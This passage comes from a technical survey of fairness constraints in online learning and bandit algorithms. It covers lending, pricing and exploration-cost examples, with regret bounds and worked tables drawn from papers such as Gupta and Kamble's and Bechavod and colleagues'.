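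Their proof uses two problems that differ only in the value of one team, by Δ. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² trials of that team, and each trial departs from the fair shares. Without those trials, the shares are off by about Δ in every round. If Δ = T^(−1/3), the total departure over T rounds is about T^(2/3) in either case. Sharma and colleagues give an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

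### When the measured reward is not merit

All these rules equate merit with expected reward as the learner measures it. If the measurements are biased against a group, more data make the problem worse. Suppose two groups repay at the same rate, but the lender's records understate one group's rate by five percentage points. FairBandits would eventually separate the two intervals and permanently stop choosing that group, while satisfying its definition of fairness on the recorded data.

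*The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud, 2022) models this situation. Each candidate's recorded evaluation is a linear function of their features, plus or minus a fixed bias depending on their group, plus noise. A learner that ignores the bias has linear regret if the best candidate is in the disadvantaged group but the candidate with the best evaluation is in the other. A learner that estimates and corrects the bias can avoid this, but its worst-case regret is about T^(2/3) instead of about √T, because it sometimes has to choose candidates already identified as poor when only their evaluations show the size of the bias. The extra regret disappears when all the near-best candidates belong to one group.

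This correction works because a feature is worth the same in both groups, so a constant difference in evaluations must be bias. Joseph and colleagues allow each group its own reward function, partly because the same test score may mean different things for people with and without access to tutors. A constant difference could then be either bias or a real difference in merit, and it is impossible to tell which from the evaluations alone.

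In *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019) resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the average unbiased reward is the same in both groups. In their example, a loan agency soon sees a down payment, which is biased against one group, but learns about final repayment only much later. They define regret in terms of the unbiased reward, and the learner can treat any difference between group averages as bias and correct for it. If the groups' true averages differ, this correction would lead the learner to favour worse candidates.

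*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness* considers sellers or creators who can also distort the measurements by tampering with ratings and clicks. The paper proves that a small total amount of tampering, growing at most logarithmically with T, can cause unfair decisions in a constant fraction of rounds without changing the order of regret. This is possible because favouring one of two nearly equal options loses almost no reward. A platform that monitored only its revenue could therefore miss the unfairness. As a remedy, the paper makes the learner require a wider margin before favouring anyone when it expects more tampering. For linear rewards, a total tampering budget of C then adds regret of order C, and no fair learner can do better.

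## Treating similar people alike when they arrive at different times

A lender may treat everyone in the same round fairly and still treat two identical applicants differently if they apply a year apart. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2018) extends the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues to people who arrive at different times. The lender's regret is linear if the extended condition protects both earlier and later applicants. If it protects only later applicants, the lender can learn, though sometimes much more slowly.

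### When the first decision binds all later ones

The lender chooses a loan amount x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest loan it offers, and every applicant prefers a larger loan. Applicants belong to finitely many types and arrive as independent draws from a fixed distribution. A public metric d gives the distance between types. The lender is fair-across-time if, for any two rounds t and s,

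|xₜ − xₛ| ≤ K · d(cₜ, cₛ)

where cₜ is the type of the applicant in round t, and K sets how much treatment may vary with distance. Applicants of the same type are at distance zero, so they must receive the same amount whenever they apply. Letting K grow with the time between two applications would loosen the rule for similar types but not for identical ones, because K times zero is still zero.

Gupta and Kamble give the example of a bank new to a market. It sees only each applicant's age and does not know whether younger or older people default more often. It must lend every later 18-year-old the same amount it lends the first.

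This can be expensive. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are young and half are old, and the metric puts the two ages so far apart that the rule doesn't link them. One group defaults 10% of the time and the other 30%, but the bank doesn't know which is which. It earns 25% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount on a default. Its expected profit per unit lent is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.125 in the safer group and 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.125 in the riskier one, so it should lend the maximum to the safer group and nothing to the other.

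If the first applicant is young, the bank might compromise and lend half the maximum. Compared with an informed bank, it then loses 0.0625 of the maximum loan on every young applicant, either because it lends too little to a safe group or because it lends too much to a risky one. Any other amount increases the loss in one of the two cases. Over 10,000 applicants, the bank loses about 312 times the maximum loan, half of the 625 that an informed bank would earn. The bank soon learns from repayments which group is safer, but it can use this knowledge only for the group it has not yet served. A tolerance of 0.1 would let the bank move from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4, but this would only reduce the loss to 250.

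The general theorem applies whenever two possible models of repayment each have a unique best Lipschitz rule and the two rules differ. Every lender that is fair-across-time then has linear regret under at least one of the models, compared with the best Lipschitz rule for that model.

To prove this, take a type c to which the two best rules assign different amounts. The first applicant is of type c with some positive probability P(c). If so, the lender gives that applicant some amount x and must then give x to every later applicant of type c. Let U(w) be the highest average profit that a fixed Lipschitz rule can earn under model w, and U(w, x) the highest if the rule must give x to type c. Since x can't be the best amount under both models, the larger of the two gaps U(w) − U(w, x) is positive. This larger gap varies continuously with x, so it never falls below some positive number γ. The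 regret under one of the models is therefore at least P(c) · γT, minus a constant.

The theorem does not cover cases where one rule is best under every model. If the two groups defaulted at rates of 10% and 12%, for example, both would be profitable, and the bank could lend everyone the maximum from the start. The theorem also leaves out ties. If loans to young applicants broke even under one model, any amount would be optimal for them under that model, and the bank could choose the amount that is optimal under the other. Gupta and Kamble note that a small random change in expected profits removes such ties.

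This failure occurs because the lender starts without knowing the right model and cannot undo its first decisions. It can happen even without an adversary or a change in the population. A lender that knew the right model could apply the best Lipschitz rule from the first round and have no regret.

### Letting treatment improve but never worsen

Gupta and Kamble's alternative, fairness-in-hindsight, compares each person only with those who came before:

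xₜ ≥ xₛ − K · d(cₜ, cₛ) for every earlier round s

The loan for a given type can grow but never shrink. Gupta and Kamble compare this with legal precedent, which binds later rulings but rarely reopens earlier ones, and with shops that lower the price of a new product over time.

A lender that already knows the right model gains almost nothing from the extra freedom in the long run. Its past decisions set a floor for each type, and together these floors form a rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so lending at the floors earns no more than the best fixed rule. Lending above a floor may earn more, but it permanently raises that floor, so the lender can collect each such gain only once. Gupta and Kamble prove that the total gain never exceeds a constant, however many applicants arrive.

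The freedom to treat later applicants more generously matters a great deal to a lender that has to learn. The algorithm Cautious Fair Exploration (CAFE) starts by giving everyone the same small loan ε and updates the likelihood of every possible model after each repayment or default. It stops exploring once one model is more than T times as likely as each of its rivals. It then treats that model as correct and uses the best Lipschitz rule that gives everyone at least ε. The switch is fair-in-hindsight because nobody receives less than the ε that earlier applicants received.

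In the example with two age groups, suppose that default rates don't depend on the size of the loan. With 10,000 applicants, CAFE can set ε to 1/10,000, and it needs about 70 applicants to find out which group is safer. It forgoes profits of about 4 or 5 times the maximum loan, compared with at least 312 times under fairness-across-time.

Small loans may tell the lender much less than large ones, however. If almost everyone repays a tiny loan, the lender learns little about who would repay a big one. A larger ε speeds up learning, but the lender must then go on lending at least ε to people it knows will probably default. Suppose the information from each applicant shrinks like ε^M as ε becomes small. Exploration then takes about (log T)/ε^M rounds, and the permanent minimum loan costs about εT in total. The choice ε = T^(−1/(M+1)) balances the two, apart from the logarithm, and gives regret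 of order T^(M/(M+1)) · log T. For a million applicants, ignoring constants, and ignoring the logarithm in the last two rows:

| Information from small loans | Starting loan ε | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Same as from large loans (M = 0) | 0.000001 | log T, or 14 |
| Proportional to the loan (M = 1) | 0.001 | √T, or 1,000 |
| Proportional to its square (M = 2) | 0.01 | T^(2/3), or 10,000 |

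No lender that is fair-in-hindsight can improve on these exponents in the worst case. In the proof for M = 2, all applicants are of one type, and each loan brings a gain or a loss of 1. The probability of a gain is (1 + x)/2 under the good model and (1 − x)/2 under the bad model, so the best loan is 1 under the good model and 0 under the bad one. When x is small, both models are close to a fair coin flip, and telling them apart takes about 1/x² rounds. A lender that waits loses nearly 1 per round if the good model is correct. A lender that raises its loans to x too early loses x in every remaining round if the bad model is correct, because it can't lower them again. With x = T^(−1/3), both total losses are of order T^(2/3).

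Without the fairness rule, the lender could offer the maximum loan to the first applicant, learn the right model at once, and have regret of at most 1. Even when small loans are fully informative, the rule can raise regret from a constant to the order of log T. A mistaken increase is permanent and adds regret proportional to T, so the lender must reduce the probability of such a mistake to about 1/T before it raises its loans.

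The guarantee for CAFE also assumes that the relation between loans and repayment never changes, and Gupta and Kamble leave changing conditions to later work. A single downturn can make regret linear again. Suppose all applicants are of one type and each unit lent earns 0.125 in the first 5,000 rounds. In the next 5,000 rounds, it either continues to earn 0.125 or loses 0.25. Let x be the amount the lender offers at the halfway point. If the gains continue, the lender has already forgone at least 625(1 − x). If they end, it has earned at most 625x and must now lose at least 1,250x because it can't reduce its loans, so it does worse by at least 625x than if it had never lent anything. Regret is therefore at least 312 in one of the two cases. A lender free to cut its loans could avoid linear regret with an ordinary no-regret algorithm.

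### Who pays for the learning

An obvious objection is that people who apply while the lender is still learning are treated worse than identical people who apply later. In the example with 70 exploration rounds, about 35 reliable borrowers receive practically nothing, while thousands of identical people later receive the maximum loan. When small loans are less informative, thousands of reliable borrowers may receive practically nothing. Jabbari and colleagues rejected an exemption for the learning period on similar grounds.

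Gupta and Kamble reply that a decision can be fair given the history at the time, even if it looks unfair once someone else receives more. CAFE also treats all early applicants alike, so none of them can point to an earlier person who did better. This reply is most convincing when people can return. An early applicant who applies again must get at least as much as before, and a safe one gets the larger loan once the lender has learned. Someone who received a long prison sentence while a court was being cautious has no such remedy. The rule also assumes that everyone agrees on which decisions are better for the person, which is doubtful even for loans, since a large loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it.

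Heidari and Krause's 2018 paper, *Preventing disparate treatment in sequential decision making*, requires similar treatment only for people who arrive within a fixed number of rounds of each other, as Gupta and Kamble describe it. Heidari and Krause's algorithm eventually settles on the correct prediction rule with high probability. They study only learning, whereas Gupta and Kamble also count the profits lost during learning.

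With a time window, old decisions expire only if there are long enough gaps between similar people. If identical applicants keep arriving within the window, each must be treated like the last, so the first decision still determines how all of them are treated. In the example with two age groups, a bank with a ten-round window can change how it treats young applicants only after ten consecutive rounds without one, which takes about 2,000 rounds on average. With a 100-round window, it would take about 10³⁰ rounds. Time windows are therefore better suited to populations where close matches are rare.

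*Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) compares each decision with earlier ones using constraints more general than the Lipschitz condition. These constraints can limit the ratio between two people's treatment as well as the difference, and they can allow larger disparities in one direction than in the other.

### An auditor who recognizes unfairness

All of these rules require a known metric. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with an auditor who can recognize unfair treatment but cannot say how similar two people are. In each round, the learner sees k people, gives each a probability of being chosen, and picks one. The auditor then lists every pair of people whose probabilities differ by more than the distance between them, without saying by how much. The learner also sees a reward for the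 person it picked, and the average reward is a linear function of that person's features.

They assume that the auditor's judgements follow a Mahalanobis distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance after a linear transformation of the features:

d(x, y) = ‖Ax − Ay‖

The matrix A is unknown, but the squared distance is a linear function of the entries of AᵀA. With n features, the learner therefore has about n² numbers to discover, and each objection from the auditor rules out some possibilities.

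The learner has two conflicting goals when it chooses which possible metric to act on. To learn the true metric quickly, it should choose one in the middle of the remaining possibilities, so that any objection eliminates a large share of them. To earn high rewards, it should choose the metric that permits the most rewarding decisions, but that metric lies at the edge of the remaining possibilities, so an objection may eliminate very few. Gillen and colleagues first solve the problem for known rewards by combining linear programming with an existing method for learning a linear function from weak feedback, then extend the solution to unknown rewards.

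Their learner has regret of order n√T + k²n² log T, up to logarithmic factors, against the best fair policy. Violations larger than 1/T occur in at most on the order of k²n² log(nT) rounds. This bound grows only logarithmically with T, but its other factors can be large. With five people per round and ten features, it is about 40,000 rounds out of a million, ignoring constants.

The fairness constraint applies only to people in the same round. Gillen and colleagues argue that an algorithm should be able to improve without being tied to choices it made before learning anything about the metric. They also report that, if the constraint applied across rounds, it would be easy to construct cases where no learner could have both vanishing average regret and a number of violations that grows more slowly than T. The bank with two age groups shows why tolerating some violations wouldn't help. If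 the bank changed its policy after 70 applicants, every later applicant from the safer group would receive far more than the early ones did, so about half of all rounds would involve a violation.

### Turning objections into training examples

*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) drops the Mahalanobis assumption. The auditor may use any symmetric, non-negative measure of similarity, may change it from round to round, and needs to report only one unfair pair per round, even if there are several. The learner now predicts a yes-or-no outcome for each of the k people and sees all the outcomes afterwards.

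Their method converts the problem into ordinary online learning without a fairness constraint. Suppose the auditor objects that the learner gave Ana a much higher probability of approval than Ben. The learner adds C artificial copies of Ana to its data, labelled as defaulters, and C copies of Ben, labelled as repayers. If π(Ana) and π(Ben) are the approval probabilities under some policy π, its expected number of mistakes on the copies is

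C · π(Ana) + C · (1 − π(Ben)) = C + C · (π(Ana) − π(Ben))

The copies therefore penalize any policy in proportion to how differently it treats Ana and Ben. An ordinary no-regret algorithm trained on the enlarged data accounts for both accuracy and fairness.

The auditor objects only when the gap exceeds what a fair policy allows by more than some margin ε. The learner therefore makes at least Cε more mistakes on the copies than any fair policy does, and at most k fewer on the k real people. If C is at least (k + 1)/ε, every round with an objection adds at least 1 to the learner's regret on the enlarged data. This seems to imply that a learner with low regret must have few violations, which the 2020 conference version of the paper claimed.

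The inference is wrong because the learner may beat the best fair policy in rounds without objections, and this gain can offset violations in other rounds. Suppose one kind of applicant always repays and another always defaults, but the auditor considers them identical. Two people arrive each round. They are of different kinds in 1% of rounds and of the same kind otherwise, and both kinds are equally common. With ε = 0.1, the method uses C = 30 copies.

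| Policy | Mistakes per round | Penalty per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone (fair) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Approve only the repaying kind (unfair) | 0 | 30 in 1% of rounds, or 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every fair policy makes at least one mistake per round because it must treat both kinds alike. A no-regret learner therefore moves towards the unfair policy and violates the fairness constraint in 1% of rounds forever.

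In the corrected version, Bechavod, Jung and Wu add a term for the learner's regret in rounds without violations and assume that this term is not negative. Under that assumption, both regret and violations are of order √T. They argue that the assumption is plausible when applicants are similar from round to round, since a policy that is fair in one round is then likely to be fair in the others. In the example, most rounds contain only one kind of applicant, so passing the auditor's check in those rounds is little evidence that a policy is fair in the mixed ones.

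Using more copies avoids the assumption. In the example, more than 100 copies would make the unfair policy unattractive. If the mixed rounds were ten times rarer, it would take more than 1,000, so C has to grow with T to cover every case. But a larger C also makes the enlarged problem harder and raises the regret bound. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) gives a resulting bound of order T^(7/9) for both regret and violations.

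### Panels of auditors and missing outcomes

Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, study a lender that sees repayment only from the applicants it approves. They assign a loss of 1/2 to every rejection, 0 to approving someone who repays, and 1 to approving someone who defaults. Approving an applicant instead of rejecting them then lowers the loss by 1/2 if they would repay and raises it by 1/2 if they would default, whereas the true difference is 1 in both cases. This halves every difference in loss between two policies but doesn't change which is better, so the lender never needs to know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

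They also replace the single auditor with a panel, because any one person may be biased. A violation counts if a chosen fraction of the panel objects. For any pair, the auditors can be ordered from strictest to most lenient, and whenever one objects, all the stricter ones object too. If three of five auditors must object, the third-strictest decides. The panel therefore behaves like a single auditor for each pair, although the deciding member may differ from pair to pair.

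With C = T^(1/5) copies, the algorithm has regret and violations of order T^(4/5). It must keep a weight for every prediction rule, which is impractical when there are many. A version that instead searches for the best rule on past data is faster, but its bound is of order T^(41/45), or about 290,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

Bechavod improves these rates by adjusting the penalty over time. The penalty rises when the auditors object and otherwise gradually falls, so the learner doesn't have to commit in advance to a large penalty that may be unnecessary. The method works with any panel rule under which an additional objection can never cancel a violation. For example, a violation might count if one senior auditor objects or if four out of five members do. Unless some auditor has a veto, the members must report every pair they object to. If each reported only one, they might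 name different pairs and miss one that enough of them objected to.

The figures in brackets are for a million rounds and leave out constants and other factors:

| Learner | Outcomes seen | Regret | Rounds with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillen and colleagues | Only for the person chosen | √T (1,000) | log T (14) |
| Bechavod, Jung and Wu, with more copies | All | T^(7/9) (46,000) | T^(7/9) (46,000) |
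| Bechavod | All | √T (1,000) | T^(3/4) (32,000) |
| Bechavod and Roth | Only for those approved | T^(4/5) (63,000) | T^(4/5) (63,000) |
| Bechavod | Only for those approved | T^(2/3) (10,000) | T^(5/6) (100,000) |

Bechavod's learner can also reduce violations by allowing more regret. For example, when it sees all outcomes, it can bring both to the order of T^(2/3). The omitted factors matter in practice, such as the k^(11/4) in Bechavod's regret bound for full feedback, where k is the number of people per round. With five people per round, that factor is about 84.

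### Why these learners succeed

These learners can change their policy between rounds without breaking the rule, because the auditor never compares applicants from different rounds. Bechavod notes this limitation and cites Gupta and Kamble for the result that comparing applicants across rounds leads to linear regret.

The learners are also allowed to violate the constraint some of the time. They could hardly learn it otherwise, since the auditor never states a distance and they find the limits mainly by crossing them. A learner could avoid all violations by treating everyone identically, but its regret might then be linear.

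Regret here compares the learner with the best policy that is fair in every round. In the example with two kinds of applicants, the best fair policy makes one mistake per round, while the best unfair policy makes none. If the unfair policy were the benchmark, a learner that treated both kinds alike would have linear regret.

The protection depends on how many people the lender considers together. With one applicant per round, there are no pairs to compare, so the lender complies whatever it does. If it decides on applications once a month, the auditor can compare everyone who applied that month, but someone who applied a day too late has no claim to be treated like them. The counts also don't reflect the scale of a violation, because a round with one unfair pair counts the same as a round with fifty.

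If applicants are independent draws from one distribution, a lender could learn for a while and then permanently adopt the average of its past policies. Bechavod, Jung and Wu prove that this average policy is approximately fair for all but a small share of random pairs of applicants. After T rounds, that share is of order T^(−1/4), or about 3% for a million rounds. The proof again relies on their assumption about rounds without violations. Once the policy is fixed, identical people receive the same treatment whenever they apply. However, the lender stops learning, and the guarantee doesn't cover people who applied during the learning period.

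## Group constraints when only some outcomes are seen

A lender that sees repayment only from the people it approves cannot calculate its false positive rates from its own records. Every defaulter on record received a loan, so the recorded rate is 100% in each group, whatever the true rates are. To estimate the true rates, the lender has to approve some people it would otherwise reject, and a constraint that holds in every round also applies to those approvals. A shop that must limit the price gap between two groups of customers has a similar problem because it sees demand only at the prices it charges. Both must satisfy a constraint before they know which decisions satisfy it. The resulting loss is small in some problems and large in others, and it may fall mostly on one group.

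*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what an analyst can learn from a fixed data set about the best combinations of fairness and accuracy when some outcomes are missing. If the fairness measure is demographic parity, missing outcomes make only accuracy harder to measure, since approval rates depend on decisions alone. With equal false positive rates, both fairness and accuracy become harder to measure.

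### Equal false positive rates in every round

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, assume that applicants are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution, and that the lender sees each applicant's group. Before each applicant arrives, the lender chooses a policy, which may pick at random among several prediction rules. The policy's false positive rates on the whole population may differ between groups by at most a set amount. The lender must meet this limit in every round, except with some small probability. The results also hold for false negative rates.

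Regret compares the lender with the most accurate policy that satisfies a slightly stricter limit than the lender's own. The difference between the two limits is the slack. The lender needs slack because it cannot verify from a finite sample that a policy is exactly within its limit. Without slack, regret is in general linear.

The lender starts by approving everyone. This policy has a false positive rate of 100% in both groups, so it is perfectly fair for any population, and it reveals every outcome. After about √T approvals, the lender discards every policy that looks too unfair on this sample and runs a bandit algorithm on the rest. Bechavod and colleagues handle the missing outcomes by assigning the same loss to every rejection, a technique that Bechavod and Roth later used under individual fairness.

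The lender can mix rules at random in infinitely many ways, but needs to consider only mixtures of two rules. If we plot each rule as a point, with its error rate on one axis and its gap in false positive rates on the other, the mixtures fill the polygon around these points. The most accurate permitted policy lies on an edge of the polygon, which joins two rules.

For a slack of β, regret is of order 1/β² + √T, up to logarithmic factors, because estimating a rate to within β takes about 1/β² outcomes. With a million applicants, leaving out constants:

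| Slack in false positive rates | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| 3.2 points, or T^(−1/4) | 1,000 |
| 1 point, or T^(−1/3) | 10,000 |
| 0.4 points, or T^(−2/5) | 63,000 |
| 0.1 points, or T^(−1/2) | 1,000,000 |

At a slack of one point, a much simpler method does equally well. The lender approves everyone for about T^(2/3) rounds, then adopts the best policy that appears fair. Bechavod and colleagues call this method's regret suboptimal, which is true only for lenders that can accept more slack.

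No algorithm can improve on this trade-off. The proof uses two possible populations and two prediction rules, besides approving or rejecting everyone. The lender may have a gap of at most γ, and the benchmark must have no gap at all. For γ equal to one percentage point, the figures are:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 25% wrong, gap of 4 points | 23% wrong, no gap |
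| Second rule | 23% wrong, no gap | 25% wrong, gap of 4 points |
| Approve or reject everyone | 50% wrong, no gap | 50% wrong, no gap |

A policy may follow the unfair rule at most a quarter of the time, since a quarter of 4 points is 1 point. Until the lender knows which rule is unfair, it can follow each only about a quarter of the time. The other half of the time, it has to approve or reject people regardless of their features. About 37% of its decisions are then wrong, compared with 23% under the best fair rule. The two populations differ by an amount proportional to γ, so telling them apart takes on the order of 1/γ² applicants.

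This shows how fast regret grows as the limit tightens, but the constant in the proof is too small to be informative about a particular lender. For a limit of one point, the proof guarantees less than one round of such mistakes.

Regret rises because the lender has to be fair in every round before it knows the population. The proof works even if the lender sees every outcome, so one-sided feedback is not the reason for the trade-off.

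Blum and colleagues prove that a no-regret learner cannot always achieve equal false negative rates, even when the rates must be equal only over the long run. The results differ because Bechavod and colleagues assume a fixed distribution, so early applicants remain informative about later ones, and neither group's repayers arrive mostly while the lender's policy is harsh.

Constraints on group averages also require less certainty than rules about pairs of people. Under Joseph and colleagues' rule, the lender had to know which applicant was better before favouring either, and learning a conjunction could take exponentially long. Bechavod and colleagues need no assumption about how repayment depends on features, but they do assume that defaulters from each group make up a constant share of applicants. If that share is 1% for group B, a thousand approvals include only about ten defaulters from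 the group, and the estimated false positive rate can easily be off by 15 percentage points.

Blum and Lykouris also explore at random when groups overlap, but require low regret for each group rather than equal rates. Kher and colleagues give fairness a weight in the learner's score instead of imposing a hard limit. In their experiments with classifiers, language models and human labelers, this method had substantially lower regret than the baselines.

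### When a price limit depends on unknown demand

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models*, study a seller that sets a price for each of two groups in every period and sees how much each group buys. Let m₁ and m₂ be the prices that would earn the most from each group if there were no constraint. The prices p₁ and p₂ that the seller actually charges must satisfy

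|p₁ − p₂| ≤ λ · |m₁ − m₂|

in every period. With λ = 0.5, the seller may keep half of the gap it would otherwise choose. A regulator could apply the same λ to every product, whereas a limit in dollars would have to vary from product to product. The drawback is that the seller does not know m₁ and m₂ at the start.

The constraint raises the best achievable regret from order √T to order T^(4/5), up to logarithmic factors, for any fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1. Regret compares the seller with one that knows demand and obeys the same constraint, so it excludes the revenue lost to the constraint.

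That revenue can be small. In one of Chen and colleagues' test markets, the first group buys 0.6 − p/10 units per period at price p, and the second buys 0.8 − p/10. The best prices are 3 and 4, which earn 2.5 per period. With λ = 0.5, the best permitted prices are 3.25 and 3.75, which earn only 0.5% less. But the constraint makes revenue much more sensitive to estimation errors:

| Size of the error | Revenue lost per period without the constraint | Revenue lost per period with it |
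|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0026 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0.000025 |

Without the constraint, the seller aims for the top of a revenue curve, which is flat there, so a price that is off by e loses only e²/10. The constraint keeps both prices on the slopes of their curves. If the seller underestimates the gap between m₁ and m₂ by e, it has to narrow the gap between its own prices by e/2, which loses about e/40. It cannot overestimate the gap instead, because it would then violate the constraint.

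Flat peaks are also hard to locate. After n periods of testing, the seller knows its revenue at a given price to within about 1/√n, which locates the top of the curve only to within about n^(−1/4). Without the constraint this hardly matters, because the loss per period is proportional to the square of the error, or 1/√n. With the constraint, the loss per period is about n^(−1/4). Testing has a cost of its own, since m₁ and m₂ lie away from the prices the seller will eventually charge. Total regret is therefore about

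n + T · n^(−1/4)

and the best choice is n = T^(4/5).

If the limit is a known amount of money, the seller can skip this search and look directly for the best pair of prices with that gap. Chen and colleagues show that a simple method then has regret of order T^(2/3), and they note that √T may be possible. Ignoring constants, the rates compare as follows:

| Limit on the price gap | Order of regret | After a million periods | Periods until average regret falls to 0.01 |
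|---|---|---|---|
| None | √T | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Known amount, simple method | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Share of the unconstrained gap | T^(4/5) | 63,000 | 10 billion |

The seller can search without breaking the rule by charging both groups the same price, just as the lender could approve everyone. It tests two prices, one third and two thirds of the way along the possible range. It then drops the third of the range beyond the worse price and repeats until the range is about T^(−1/5) wide. Next, for about T^(3/5) periods, it tries different average prices while keeping the price gap slightly below the estimated limit. It then uses the best pair of prices.

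The test lengths in the proof are impractical. For the market above and a million periods, each test price would need more than ten billion periods of testing, so the simulations must have used much shorter tests. Regret in those simulations, which used exponential demand and between 100,000 and a million periods, grew at about the predicted rate or more slowly.

To prove that no seller can do better, Chen and colleagues construct two nearly identical markets. The first group's best price is 1 in one market and 1 + √h/4 in the other, where h is small. Demand differs only at low prices, by an amount proportional to h. The second group's best price is 2, so the fair prices lie well above the range where the markets differ. Telling the markets apart takes about 1/h² periods at low prices, each with a constant loss. A seller that doesn't tell them apart has to obey the tighter of the two limits,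 which loses about √h per period in the other market. With h = T^(−2/5), both losses are of order T^(4/5).

A stricter limit can make learning easier. With λ = 0, the seller charges everyone the same price, so it does not need to know m₁ and m₂ and can achieve regret of order √T. A limit on the percentage difference between the two prices should avoid the difficulty too, since the seller can check it without knowing demand. Chen and colleagues prefer their rule partly because it reflects how much the constraint costs the seller.

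The result also assumes that demand curves can take almost any shape. If the seller knew that demand was linear, sales at any price would help it estimate m₁ and m₂. Chen and colleagues leave open how much this would lower regret. They also consider limiting the gap in demand instead of the gap in price. The seller then cannot guarantee compliance in the first periods because it has not yet observed demand. They therefore replace the limit with a penalty, and the best regret rate is again T^(4/5).

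Other fairness constraints slow learning by different amounts. *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* (2023) lets prices depend on each customer's features and proves a lower bound on regret of order T^(2/3). The best fair price is a linear function of the features, so a seller that charges it cannot separate the effect of price on sales from the effect of the features. To separate them, the seller must sometimes charge worse prices. By contrast, *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) gives an algorithm that achieves the best possible regret, of order √T, under a price constraint when buyers can learn how fair the pricing policy is.

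In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, the Lipschitz condition forces the learner to locate the boundary between people who should get one option and people who should get another. In d ≥ 4 dimensions, this adds regret of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)). For d = 6, the order is T^(4/5), the same as in Chen and colleagues' pricing problem.

### Who bears the cost of exploration

A learner usually has to try options that turn out to be worse, which leaves the people who get them worse off. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) show in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* that one group's presence can worsen another's outcomes, even when a single policy is best for everyone.

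In their example, a navigation service sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can reach both. The service uses LinUCB, a version of UCB for options with features, which tends to favour the bridge it has less data on. When the service has both groups as users, it has far more data on the top bridge, so it sends minority users who can reach both over the bottom one. If it served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send those same users over the top one.

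Suppose the top bridge is better by 1/√T. The minority's regret is then constant if the service runs on the minority alone, but of order √T if the majority is present. If the bottom bridge is better by the same amount, the two regrets swap. No algorithm can always match the lower of the two regrets, because detecting a difference of 1/√T takes about T observations, so any algorithm will often choose wrongly in at least one of the two cases.

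The harm in this example is small in absolute terms. With a million users, only about 2,500 have a choice, and the worse bridge lowers each one's expected reward by 0.001, for a total expected loss of about 2.5. LinUCB also has no better information when it serves the minority alone. It chooses the right bridge in that case only because it happens to have tried that bridge less.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example somewhat pathological because the difference between the bridges depends on the number of users. They show that if the difference stays fixed while the number of users grows, then in the long run the majority can only help the minority. But their analysis ignores any regret that grows more slowly than log T, so it does not show that the earliest minority users are unharmed.

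Raghavan and colleagues also give conditions under which the harm nearly disappears. If the features of the available options include a little random variation, ordinary choices produce enough information about all the options, so the learner doesn't need deliberate experiments. It can choose whatever looks best so far and update its estimates in batches, with regret at most of order T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. The minority does almost as well as it could under any algorithm, with or without the majority. The two bridges have no such variation, since each trip reveals something about only one of them.

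### Dividing an unavoidable cost

Baek and Farias ask how groups should share necessary exploration. Suppose a new treatment is available to groups A and B, and each group also has its own established treatment. The average benefit is 0 for the new treatment, 0.5 for A's established one and 0.7 for B's. Ruling out the new treatment takes about 2(ln T)/Δ² trials, where Δ is its shortfall against the established treatment, which gives 8 ln T trials for A and about 4.1 ln T for B. Each trial reduces the expected benefit by 0.5 in A and 0.7 in B.

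If the groups share their data, 8 ln T trials are enough for both, and total regret is lowest when all of them are conducted on A. UCB produces this division by itself. Its upper confidence bound for the new treatment rises slowly over time and falls after each trial. Whenever the bound passes 0.5, the next patient from A gets the new treatment and the bound falls again. The bound therefore almost never reaches 0.7, the level at which a patient from B would get the new treatment.

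Baek and Farias prove that this happens generally when each group has a fixed set of options. Any policy that minimizes total regret leaves the group with the lowest achievable reward no better off than it would be alone, provided no other group ties with it for lowest. They call such policies arbitrarily unfair because their welfare measure is then minus infinity. This overstates the result, since group A loses nothing by sharing its data, though all the gains go to B.

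The proposed remedy comes from Nash's theory of bargaining. A group's gain is its regret when it learns alone minus its regret when the groups learn together. The Nash solution maximizes the sum of the logarithms of these gains, which is equivalent to maximizing their product. It is the only solution that leaves no way to increase one group's gain without reducing another's, treats identical groups identically, does not depend on the units of measurement, and stays the same when alternatives that were not chosen are removed. In the example, if B takes on a share q of the trials, A gains 4q and B gains 2.86 − 5.6q, in multiples of ln T. The product is largest when q is about 26%.

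*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) instead minimizes the regret of whichever group has the most, and studies finite horizons instead of the long run. Applied to the long-run figures in this example, that goal gives both groups the same regret. In multiples of ln T:

| | A's regret | B's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
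| Nash solution | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |
| Lowest maximum regret | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

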